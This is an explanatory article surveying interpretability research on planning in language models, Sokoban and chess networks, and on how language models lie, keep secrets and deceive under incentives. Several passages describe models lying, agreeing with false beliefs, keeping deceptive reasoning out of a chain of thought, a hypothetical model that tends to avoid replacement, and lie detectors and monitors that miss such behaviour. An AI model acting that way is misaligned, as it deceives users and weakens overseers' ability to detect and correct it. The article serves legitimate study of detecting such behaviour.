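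The models with 4 and 8 billion weights were in between. Their graphs contained many more features for the coming noun when they got "an" right than when they got it wrong, while the largest model had many of these features in both cases. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features while holding all later features fixed, the effect was much weaker than before. So a feature for "accountant" raises the score of "an" mostly through later features that select the article, and not directly, as it might if the two words were merely associated.

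Ma and Rui studied rhyming by measuring how much better a probe could predict the coming rhyme at the line break than at the first token of the second line. This gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion in the Gemma-3 family. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion weights and clearly positive in the largest models.

The models' use of that information didn't grow as smoothly. Ma and Rui also replaced the hidden states at the line break in every layer at once. This redirected the rhyme in 67% of Gemma-3-27B's samples, but in at most 7% for each of the 13 other models, including 2% for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest. In Gemma-3-27B, control over the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through the five attention heads they had identified. When Ma and Rui changed only the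 information that these heads bring from the rhyme word to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state in the most sensitive layer. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break also works in Gemma-2-9B, which is about an eighth the size of Llama-3.1-70B. Size evidently helps, but differences in design or training between model families can matter more.

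Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why planning appears late. In the first stage of training, a model predicts each token of someone else's text. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the model can still predict "accountant" from a correct sentence despite its poor preparation. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own mistakes, so preparing helps it more. Maar and colleagues found that chat-trained models score higher on planning than the same models before chat training, which fits this idea but doesn't isolate the cause. If the idea is right, results from models with little reinforcement learning may understate how much current reasoning models plan.

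### Features that happen to help later

Much of the early information about later tokens has a simpler explanation than planning. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways a hidden state could contain such information. In pre-caching, the model computes features at the current position for use later, even though they don't help predict the next token. The simpler explanation, called breadcrumbs, is that the model computes only features that help predict the next token, and these also happen to be useful later. For example, identifying a text as a recipe helps a model predict the next word, and anyone who reads that feature can also guess that "oven" will appear soon.

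To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, the researchers used myopic training, which does not reward a model for computing something at one position that improves its predictions at later ones. This should make a model much worse if it normally relies on pre-caching. They found little sign of pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 from 2019, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation, but pre-caching became more important in larger models.

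*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) later tested Gemma 2 by training a simple linear predictor to read tokens up to five positions further ahead from the model's hidden states. It compared how heavily the predictor relied on each feature with how far that feature seemed to result from pre-caching. The correlation was negative at every distance, so pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features with a direct use. The paper takes this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

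Breadcrumbs can explain the artificial grammar result, where a model's position in a sentence restricts both the next token and the ones soon after. They can also explain much of what Dong and colleagues' probes predict, because the type of request matters throughout a response. They explain the path-finding result less well. The first token there is always node 1, so the model could write it without the information its hidden states contained about later nodes.

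The distinction also differs from the one between planning and improvising. A feature for "accountant" helps the model write "an" immediately, so it counts as useful for the next token, but it also meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning because it leads to "accountant" itself. An effective plan nearly always influences the present step. Breadcrumbs are therefore a good reason to distrust predictions made with probes alone, but they don't explain away the effect of an intervention that changes both a later word and the words leading up to it.

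### From a few tokens to several hours

All the plans traced so far are short. Claude's features for "rabbit" were active about six tokens before the word, Ma and Rui's rhymes came about eight tokens after the line break, and the longest path had six nodes. Hanna and Ameisen rarely saw planning over more than one token, even in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Researchers have traced look-ahead over several moves in game-playing networks, but games have a fixed goal and simple rules. An AI agent that spends hours on a software project pursues one aim through many thousands of tokens, and there is little reason to think it does so with a longer version of the mechanism used for rhymes.

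Maar and colleagues call a plan implicit if it exists only in hidden states and explicit if the model writes it down. The longest implicit plans proposed for language models may be those behind misleading chains of thought. Maar and colleagues argue that when a user hints at a wrong answer and the model writes a justification that arrives at it, the model must have represented that answer before it began the justification. Such a plan could last for hundreds of tokens. However, the evidence they cite is behavioural and doesn't trace the answer through the hidden states.

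For work that takes several hours, a written plan is more practical than one held only in hidden states. An agent can write a list of tasks at the start, save it to a file and reread it after finishing each one. Its hidden states then need to represent only the current task and how it fits into the list. If the agent starts a new session with only its notes, it loses any plan that existed only in its earlier hidden states. A researcher who examined the hidden states midway through the project might find "open the test file" but not the larger aim, which would be in the notes.

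A long-term goal, like a habit of deception, could also persist in the weights alone. For example, a model with a stable tendency to avoid being replaced could arrive at the same aim afresh each time it reads about its situation, without carrying a plan from one hour to the next. Searching for early information about later tokens would be a poor way to detect such a goal.

Hanna and Ameisen also note that their method may be hard to apply to hidden goals, because an attribution graph starts from a particular output, such as "rabbit", and a hidden goal may never produce one revealing word. They suggest starting instead from a broader action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, and tracing back to what caused it. A researcher would first have to identify a pattern in the hidden states that represents the whole action, and they note that few people have tried this.

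## Has a working planner ever been traced inside a neural network?

The most complete example so far is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Games suit this research because you can write out a whole solution and look for each move in the network's hidden states, whereas a couplet usually has only one planned word to look for. The Sokoban network is far simpler than a chatbot, but it shows in unusual detail what a plan inside a neural network can look like.

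In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. A player who thinks only about the next move will fail many levels.

### Plans in the Sokoban network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a type of network called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. Every layer keeps a hidden state of 32 numbers for each square of the board, and updates it from the hidden states of that square and its neighbours. The network is recurrent, so its hidden states carry over between ticks and between moves. It learned by reinforcement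 learning over 250 million moves, without the rules of the game or a planning procedure built in.

Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning in language models don't include this kind of evaluation.

To look for plans, the researchers let the network play levels to the end and labelled every square at each moment. One label gave the direction in which the network would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it wouldn't. Another gave the same information for the player's own steps. They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. From the second layer's hidden states for a three-by-three patch of squares, the probes predicted each push direction with an F1 score of 0.93 or 0.94. This score combines the share of a probe's predictions that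 are right with the share of real pushes it detects, and 1 is perfect. Probes that received only the walls, boxes and targets in the same patch scored about 0.4, so the hidden states must have contained information from outside the patch.

The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the first route led through a corridor where the player couldn't get behind the box to push it. A few ticks later, a longer route had replaced it. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-game, the network found another way round. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes kept the old route. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how often each behavior occurs.

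The effects of interventions are easier to measure. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along either. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the hidden states along the short route, and its pattern for a direction to the first square of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

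| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, probe's pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe's pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network had to compute everything after the first arrow, so the intervention changed a whole route, not just one move. Results from the random patterns varied widely between trials, so the small gap for boxes in the first layer is less convincing than the other gaps.

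A planner should also benefit from more time. Earlier researchers had found that these networks solve more levels if they have to wait before their first move. Bush and colleagues made theirs stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the routes decoded by the probes became steadily more accurate. They also designed 200 levels with a tempting mistake. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, but pushing it onto the target blocks the way to another box at the far end. The network solved none of these levels without extra time and the great majority with it.

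In a similar set of levels, the network needed more time for longer corridors. It solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors immediately, but needed two extra moves' worth of time to do the same with ten-square corridors and three with fourteen-square corridors. A search that spreads gradually back from the end of the corridor would produce this pattern. Adding an arrow at the corridor's entrance, as if the search had already arrived there, also let the network solve levels it otherwise failed. A collection of rules of thumb would not easily explain these results.

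### How a route grows and how the network drops it

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the procedure from the weights of another DRC network. The researchers didn't need probes, because single entries in the hidden states already stood for directions. The values of one entry across the whole board form a map, which they call a channel. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover 10 to 50 moves ahead. The network can therefore store different pushes for two boxes that will pass through the same square at different times.

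Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold routes. When the researchers erased the information these channels carried over from the previous move, the network's success rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

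The network extends routes with filters, which are small tables of weights that combine a square's values with those of its neighbours. Leaving out many details, the update for "right" at one square looks like this:

new "right" = f( "right" on the square to the left + "right" on the square to the right + turns − obstacles − other directions on this square )

The first term extends a route forwards, since a box pushed right from the square to the left lands on this square and can keep going. The second extends a route backwards, since a box that has to be pushed right from the square to the right must first get there, and a push from this square would do that. Routes that turn a corner add a smaller amount, which biases the network towards straight lines. The last term lets the strongest direction suppress the others, but only among the channels for the near future, so it doesn't delete plans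 for later.

Taufeeque and colleagues follow these steps in a 20-by-20 level with a dead end. Filters that respond to the image of the board first place values beside the box and the target. One chain of arrows then grows forwards from the box while another grows backwards from the target. The backward chain soon reaches a junction where it could continue up or turn left. Because this chain runs backwards, its squares are marked "down" if it continues up and "right" if it turns left. The filter for straight lines is stronger, so the squares are marked "down" and the chain continues up. It meets a wall, turns a corner and runs into a second wall.

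At the second wall, the channel's value becomes strongly negative. The filters that extended the route carry this negative value back along the route, square by square. "Down" weakens at the junction until it no longer suppresses "right", and a new branch starts to the left. This branch meets the chain growing from the box, and the route is complete.

To check this explanation, the researchers made the negative values at the second wall positive. The network then kept the dead-end path and eventually planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to collapse next to a negative value. Making that value positive saved the plan in 85.1% of cases for the distant-future channels, but only 48.9% for the near-future channels, where negative values also have other uses.

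The explanation also predicts where the network should fail. The network trained on 10 by 10 boards, and on larger boards the values in a long chain faded before the two ends met. In one family of zigzag levels, it could solve boards up to 15 squares wide. The explanation led to a repair, which few accounts of a network's internal procedure have done. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the hidden states by 1.2 let the network solve boards up to 25 squares wide.

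The network's learned goal differs slightly from what its training rewarded. Training imposed a small penalty for every move, so the network should favor short routes. It usually takes them, but only because short routes tend to connect first. When the researchers gave it two partly built routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Here, the difference between the learned goal and the rewarded one is harmless.

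The researchers found the same kinds of channels and filters in four more networks they trained from different random starting points. They still can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan wins.

### When the plans appeared in training

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it could solve only with extra time. Probe accuracy and this count rose together early in training, and the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its routes fairly well.

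Many things about a network improve in that period, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence by itself. The probes also predict the network's own later moves, which probably become easier to predict as it plays more consistently. In a second, more specific comparison, the copies that solved more levels with extra time were also those whose routes became more accurate during that time. This result links the plans to the benefit from waiting, but it doesn't show that the plans appeared first.

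In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, the competition between directions formed abruptly between 10 and 19 million moves into training, less than 1% of the 2 billion total. The weights behind it kept growing afterwards, but their pattern stayed the same. The researchers didn't measure planning behaviour at those points, so we can't tell from this result whether the mechanism or the behaviour came first.

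### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that uses a neural network to suggest moves and a separate search program to examine them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network looks ahead without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and it chooses a move in a single forward pass. It processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token, except that any square can attend to any other.

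The test used 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players. If the network looks ahead, its hidden state at h4 should affect its choice of first move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

To test this, they changed a small detail of each board, such as one piece, that affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched in hidden states from the altered board, one square at a time, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move:

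log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability the network gives that move. Swapping the hidden state at the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential of the remaining squares averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

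One attention head in the twelfth layer often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting the attention weight linking those two destinations to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

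This is strong evidence that the network uses information about a later move, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines of play. Their puzzles also favour look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, to an extent that depends heavily on the position.

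A network can also find the right plan and then not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to the same chess network to see which move each layer would choose. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. By the same criteria, the network solved 23,601 puzzles. When they repeated the earlier experiments on the failures, they found the usual signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

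Most of these failures involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The late layers seem to favour safe play, which is normally sensible. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. Since the right moves were mostly checks and captures, steering towards aggressive play might produce some of them even without look-ahead. Even so, a monitor that read the middle layers would have detected a winning plan and wrongly predicted that the network would follow it.

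### What carries over to language models

The game results show that training can produce internal planning that nobody designed, but they don't show how common this is in models that learn from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence of planning in those models as limited. Leela's training was also unusual, because its training games came from a search program and it learned to match that program's moves. Human writing also contains the results of planning, but it seldom records so directly which option a search preferred.

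The board makes plans much easier to find because every square has its own hidden state in a fixed place, so researchers know where to look for information about it. A language model's plan to restructure a program could be spread over thousands of positions, with no map on which its parts would form a route. A transformer can still learn an internal representation of a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts an experiment with a small transformer that was given only lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the position of the pieces from its hidden states, and when the experimenters edited that internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited one. The experiment shows that the model represented the current state of the game, which a planner would need to do, but not that it planned its moves.

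Once a Sokoban game is over, researchers also have a correct label for every square without extra work. For a language model, they can label a later word or the length of an answer this way, but an intermediate aim such as "get access to the server first" may never appear in the output. Researchers also know the Sokoban network's goal, so they can recognise when it abandons a plan that leads to a dead end. With an AI agent, the goal may be what they want to find out, and an abandoned plan for an unknown goal would look much like noise.

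Recurrence is probably a smaller obstacle. Unlike an ordinary language model, the recurrent Sokoban network can improve a route over many ticks without writing out intermediate steps. But the chess network isn't recurrent, and Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network, so short searches can evidently fit within one forward pass.

The Sokoban work also gives a reason to be careful with probes, even those that perform well. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the network take a different action by editing its plan for the player's movements. Editing the channels they had identified worked 53.2% of the time, while editing through an earlier probe worked 20.7%. The probe had also relied on channels that correlated with the plan but were not part of it. The researchers could discover this because they had found the real plan, whereas in a language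 model they would usually have only the probe.

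## What happens inside a model when it lies?

Lies are easier to look for in a language model than most plans are, because researchers know both the true answer and the false one. For example, they can ask for the capital of Australia, tell the model to lie, and search its hidden states for "Canberra" and "Sydney".

A lie like this has four parts. The model needs the true answer, or at least some representation of which statements are true. It needs a reason to withhold that answer, such as an instruction or a reward. It needs a substitute plausible enough to be believed. And at some point in the computation, the substitute has to become a more likely output than the true answer, or the model will answer honestly despite the instruction.

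Strategic deception also requires the model to predict the effects of its statements and to represent its own situation and the listener's beliefs. The model has to keep its goal long enough for the deception to serve that goal, and in a long conversation it has to keep later statements consistent with earlier ones. If somebody reads its chain of thought, it has to keep its reasoning about the deception out of that text.

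All of these abilities have ordinary uses. A model that tutors a student has to represent the student's mistaken beliefs to correct them, so finding such a representation isn't evidence of deception. Most experiments on lying cover only the four basic parts, because researchers prompt the model to lie and there is no real listener.

### The route of an instructed lie

Huan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to lie in one-word answers to simple factual questions. Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's answer to mark where one turn ends and the next begins. These tokens are the same for every question, but the model can still work on its answer while processing them.

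For the question about Australia's capital, the logit lens showed "Canberra" with high confidence in the late layers at the question mark, even though the instruction to lie came earlier in the prompt. The last layer then replaced it with the first formatting token, which comes next. Two positions later, the lens showed several wrong answers, including "Sydney", "Perth" and "New York", with none clearly ahead of the others. At the last formatting token, where the model outputs its answer, the lens showed "Melbourne".

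Huan and colleagues call these early appearances "rehearsal". Honest answers also appear early, so rehearsal alone isn't a sign of lying. When the model lies, however, wrong answers appear at the formatting tokens.

To find out whether the model uses what it computes there, they removed parts of the computation and had another model score how convincing the resulting lies were. Averaged over 200 prompts, the results suggest this sequence:

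1. At the formatting tokens, MLPs in roughly the first 15 layers begin to build the lie. Without them, the model often told the truth.
2. Around layer 10, the formatting tokens take in the subject of the question ("Australia").
3. Around layers 11 and 12, they take in the instruction ("lie" or "deceive").
4. Around layer 13, the last token reads the result and uses it to produce the false answer.

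The layer numbers are approximate. The researchers blocked the subject or the instruction in five neighbouring layers at a time, so the experiment can't establish that the subject arrives before the instruction.

Huan and colleagues also removed the same parts while the model was answering honestly, and this made little difference. One large drop near layer 2 was a scoring error, because the model had worded the right answer differently. They conclude that the model uses the formatting tokens specifically for lying.

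This comparison doesn't show that the extra work at the formatting tokens is specific to lying, because the model might do any extra step there. An honest model only has to recall the capital, and the logit lens shows "Canberra" before the formatting tokens begin, so the model has little left to do at those positions. A lying model has to recall the capital and then do something further with it. To isolate lying, the researchers would need to compare it with an honest task that also takes a further step, such as naming a large Australian city that isn't the capital.

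Lying seems to depend on only a few attention heads. The researchers found the head whose removal reduced lying the most, then the one that reduced it the most when removed along with the first, and so on. They used questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when honest and incorrectly when told to lie. Removing 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced lying to the model's ordinary error rate. In the examples they give, the effect also carried over to longer answers. When they asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos, the unmodified model described him as a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

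Steering had a weaker effect. Huan and colleagues compared 200 pairs of honest and lying prompts to find the direction in which the hidden states differed most, then pushed the states towards honesty in layers 10 to 15. This raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% while the prompt still told the model to lie. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 61.3% to 59.7%, so the change didn't come from general damage to the model. The researchers found a similar route in Qwen2.5-7B, although it ran through somewhat later layers.

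### Lying heads and truth heads in other models

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) had earlier found a similar concentration in Llama-2-70B. The researchers copied the outputs of attention heads from a run with an honest prompt into one with a lying prompt. Doing this in layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Only 46 heads in those layers, 0.9% of all the heads in the model, made a difference.

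Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, made the opposite swap, copying average values from lying runs of Llama-3.1-8B into honest ones. Doing this for only a handful of heads reproduced most of the effect on the answer. The most influential heads were in layers 13 to 15. Huan and colleagues studied the same model with a different method and singled out heads in layers 13 and 15. This agreement makes it less likely that either result is an accident of the method.

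Other heads help the model detect that a claim is false. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for these heads in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. He ranked each model's heads by how much their output differed between true and false statements, then ranked them again by how much it differed between prompts where the user held a correct opinion and prompts where the user held a wrong one. In Llama-3.1-70B, 57 of the top 72 heads were the same in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the typical overlap was 67%.

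When Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model agreed with users' false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its accuracy at judging statements on their own barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The shared heads therefore seem to help the model answer truthfully when a user holds a false belief. Removing them has the opposite effect to removing Huan and colleagues' lying heads, which help produce lies.

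Pandey's evidence shows that a model usually registers a user's error, but it doesn't quite support his conclusion that the model still registers the error when it gives in and agrees. He compares the average over prompts where the user's opinion is right with the average over prompts where it is wrong. The second average includes prompts where the model didn't give in, and Gemma-2-2B resisted 72% of the wrong opinions, so it might have missed the error in exactly the cases where it agreed.

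The results on instructed lying are more mixed. In seven models, the top heads for instructed lying overlapped by 25% to 74% with those for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion). That is far above chance, but in some models most of the top heads were different.

Removing a few heads may also be a poor way to stop large models from lying. In Pandey's 70-billion-parameter models, removing the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, although swapping their outputs between runs did. He attributes this to backup routes that carry the same information.

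Training can also change how a model behaves without removing the signal. Meta made Llama-3.3-70B by giving Llama-3.1-70B new chat training. This training cut the rate at which the model agreed with false beliefs from 39% to 3.5%, but 51 of the top 72 heads were still shared, down from 57.

### How the direction for truth rotates

When a model lies, its hidden states must at some point stop favouring the true answer. Yang and colleagues follow this change from layer to layer. They show a model many true and false statements, ask whether each is true, and calculate

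truth direction = average hidden state for true statements − average hidden state for false statements

They do this once with an honest prompt and once with a lying prompt, then compare the two directions in each layer:

cosine similarity = (honest direction · lying direction) / (product of their lengths)

The result is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B, it starts close to 1, begins to fall around layer 9, passes through 0 in the middle layers and ends not far from −1. A true statement therefore starts on the same side whether the model is honest or lying. By the late layers, the lying model's hidden state for a true statement is closer to an honest model's hidden state for a false one. Yang and colleagues call this change rotation.

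The late part of the rotation is unsurprising, because the last layers must prepare the model's next word, and a lying model writes "false" after a true statement. The early part is more informative, because it shows that a lying model sorts statements by their truth in much the same way as an honest one before it reverses the answer.

The same caution applies to *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, a series of blog posts that had earlier reported rotation in 15 models, including some with about 70 billion weights. One small model, with 1.8 billion weights, showed no rotation and never lied when told to. The series suggests that hidden states could reveal whether a model is capable of lying. But a model that answers truthfully under both prompts will have similar directions under both, so the late layers add little to what its answers already show. The experimenters also tried only one wording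 of the instruction, and the small model might have lied under another.

Rotation isn't specific to lying either. Yang and colleagues also gave models a puzzle in which Alice and Bob face each other across a table, with a plant on Alice's left. The model can read the answer for Alice's view from the prompt, but has to reverse left and right for Bob's. The direction that separates left from right rotated almost as much as the truth direction did in lying.

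The table shows the largest fall in cosine similarity between any layer in the first half of Llama-3.1-8B and any layer in the second half, averaged over prompt wordings. The last column shows how often a fall at least that large appeared when the researchers shuffled the labels.

| Task | Average fall (maximum 2) | Frequency with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | 1.45 | less than 0.01% |
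| Taking Bob's point of view | 1.40 | less than 0.01% |
| Agreeing with a wrong opinion on instruction | 1.16 | 63% |
| Ordinary errors | 0.88 | 0.03% |

Yang and colleagues describe rotation as present in sycophancy and absent in ordinary errors, their control. Of the two, though, only ordinary errors show a larger fall than random labels would produce, by the paper's own test. The measure is the largest fall among many pairs of layers, so noise alone can produce a high score. The results for lying and for Bob's point of view are much more convincing.

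Yang and colleagues also tested whether the heads that make the model lie produce the rotation. As they copied more of these heads from lying runs into honest ones, the answers and the truth direction shifted together. Copying random heads had almost no effect on either. The rotation and the lie therefore probably share a cause, but the experiment doesn't show that the rotation causes the lie.

### Does the truth stay readable?

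Rotation makes it harder to tell what happens inside a model when it lies, because a probe fitted to honest answers may give reversed readings of a late hidden state. The results also depend on what the probe predicts. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that probes could predict a model's "true" or "false" answer under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions, performing best around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. The paper cites this as evidence that the model preserves the facts and only later layers reverse them.

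If a model always obeys an instruction to lie about whether statements are true, its answer is always the opposite of the truth. A probe that perfectly predicts the answer therefore also predicts the truth once its output is flipped, so its accuracy can't show which of the two the hidden state represents. Yang and colleagues compare directions between honest and lying prompts, which is more informative because it shows whether the hidden states for true and false statements have swapped positions.

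Earlier probes for truth often failed on negated sentences such as "Paris is not in France". *Truth is Universal* (2024) identifies a truth direction that works across a broader set of statement types, which makes it more plausible that a probe can detect truth in general, at least for simple facts.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) looks at the moment of decision in a customer-service setting. The researchers first checked that each model could work out what the customer was entitled to. They then used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly the hidden states favoured words for the correct entitlement under an honest prompt and a deceptive one. The strength was similar under both prompts at the customer's question, but at the final decision it was weaker under the deceptive prompt in both models tested.

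This fits the example from Llama, in which "Canberra" was prominent at the question mark and lies appeared a few tokens later. The researchers describe their result as exploratory. A weaker signal may mean only that the model was less likely to output the correct answer, even though it still contained the information in another form.

### Features for keeping a secret

Unlike a list of attention heads, an attribution graph can show which concepts lie along the path that information takes through a model. Lim and colleagues used these graphs to study the ten features that appeared most often when Qwen3-4B kept a secret word hidden. The features strengthened one another, and the two that the researchers label "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" had far more outgoing connections than the rest.

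Turning down just these two features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had hidden it. Turning down other pairs from the ten did so in 46% of cases on average. Turning the two up made 17% of the revealing responses secretive, compared with 4% for the other pairs. The two features matter more than the others, but the other pairs also had a substantial effect, so the model doesn't seem to rely on these two alone.

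It is less clear what these features represent. Because the researchers began their search from words like "hidden" in the prompt, they may have found the features the model uses to process its instruction to keep the secret. Turning them down could have much the same effect as deleting the instruction, and then nothing in the prompt would lead the model to withhold the word.

### Lying or following instructions?

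The same problem affects nearly all experiments on instructed lies. Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer in French and traces how it does so. French words would appear in the hidden states before the answer, some heads would carry information from the word "French", and blocking those heads would make the model answer in English. When Huan and colleagues block attention from the formatting tokens to the word "lie", they may likewise be blocking an instruction rather than a mechanism for deception.

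Some of the lies look more like play than deceit. In *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, Llama-2-7B followed the instruction to lie but added "wink wink" and "evil grin" to its answers. Llama-3-70B claimed that the Earth was 372 years old and that time-travelling aliens had built it to store disco records. In a few cases, Llama-2-70B wrote "Sarcasm alert" and then corrected itself. These models said things they otherwise treat as false, but their answers apparently weren't meant to be believed.

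We might still learn something about other lies from this route if models reuse parts of it. Huan and colleagues tested their honesty steering on a sales agent that talked to a simulated buyer for three rounds. No prompt explicitly told the agent to lie, though some pushed it to close the sale. Steering made the agent more honest and reduced its sales, but by less than when the researchers changed the prompt to get the same honesty.

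Yang and colleagues found rotation in similar role-play. In one scenario, a legal assistant earns a reward if a client buys an expensive service that the client doesn't need. The team trained classifiers to tell three kinds of trial apart using the path that hidden states take through the layers. In instructed lying, the three kinds were honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. In role-play, they were lies, honest answers despite the incentive, and honest answers given on instruction. On role-play, a classifier trained on instructed lying was right 68% of the time, compared with 82% for one trained on role-play and about a third for guessing. The two kinds of lie therefore seem to share only part of their path.

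Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compares the two kinds of deception most directly, using Llama-3.1-70B. He gave the model a fact, a scenario and a question about the fact. In some prompts he told it to invent or omit something, and in others he only gave it an incentive to do so. He then calculated the direction that separated honest from deceptive responses in each setting.

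While the model was writing its response, the directions for instructed and spontaneous invention had a cosine similarity of 0.52. The similarity was 0.44 for omission, and it would be about 0.01 for unrelated directions. Squaring 0.52 gives 0.27, so about a quarter of the squared length of one invention direction lies along the other. The two settings clearly share something, but much of each direction is specific to its own setting.

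At the last token before the response, the similarity was only 0.05 for invention and 0.01 for omission. A probe at that position predicted spontaneous deception with 53% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. If spontaneous deception followed the route that Huan and colleagues traced, the model should be reading a finished lie at this token. The model may instead begin to deceive only while it is writing, or its hidden states may contain the decision in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

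The steering results favour the second explanation, at least in part. Directions that Luikham calculated from that position changed the model's behaviour more than directions from the response did. Pushing against the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous inventions into honest answers, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. So the position contains something that affects the model's behaviour, even though the probe can't use it to predict the outcome.

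These figures come from a small number of scenarios, and the high rate for random directions suggests that many of the inventions were easy to disturb. The figures also don't prove that the two kinds of deception share one mechanism, since two nearly unrelated directions had similar effects. However, Luikham reports the low similarity for layer 35 but steered the model at layers 19 to 32, so the directions may have been more alike where he used them.

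AI agents may give more warning because they take many steps before deceiving anyone. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that an agent's hidden states differ well before the decisive act depending on whether it will later be honest or deceptive, and that the difference grows as the task goes on. Altering those hidden states made the agents behave more honestly. This early signal doesn't contradict Luikham's result, because by the middle of a task an agent has already read and written a lot that could lead to deception.

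Spontaneous lies can still differ enough from instructed ones that a detector misses most of them. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from a model with 8 billion weights and 2% from one with 70 billion. The spontaneous lies were subtler, so the difference in detection could be due to how blatant the lies were as well as how the models produced them.

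### What an unprompted lie would need to show

Even when a model has not been told to lie, a false answer is not enough to establish that it lied. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an attempt by Wu and colleagues to detect uninstructed lying. They asked models whether one person could contact another under a set of rules, and the models made more errors in one direction than the other. The researchers then asked an easier question and compared the two answers to see whether the model had contradicted its own belief.

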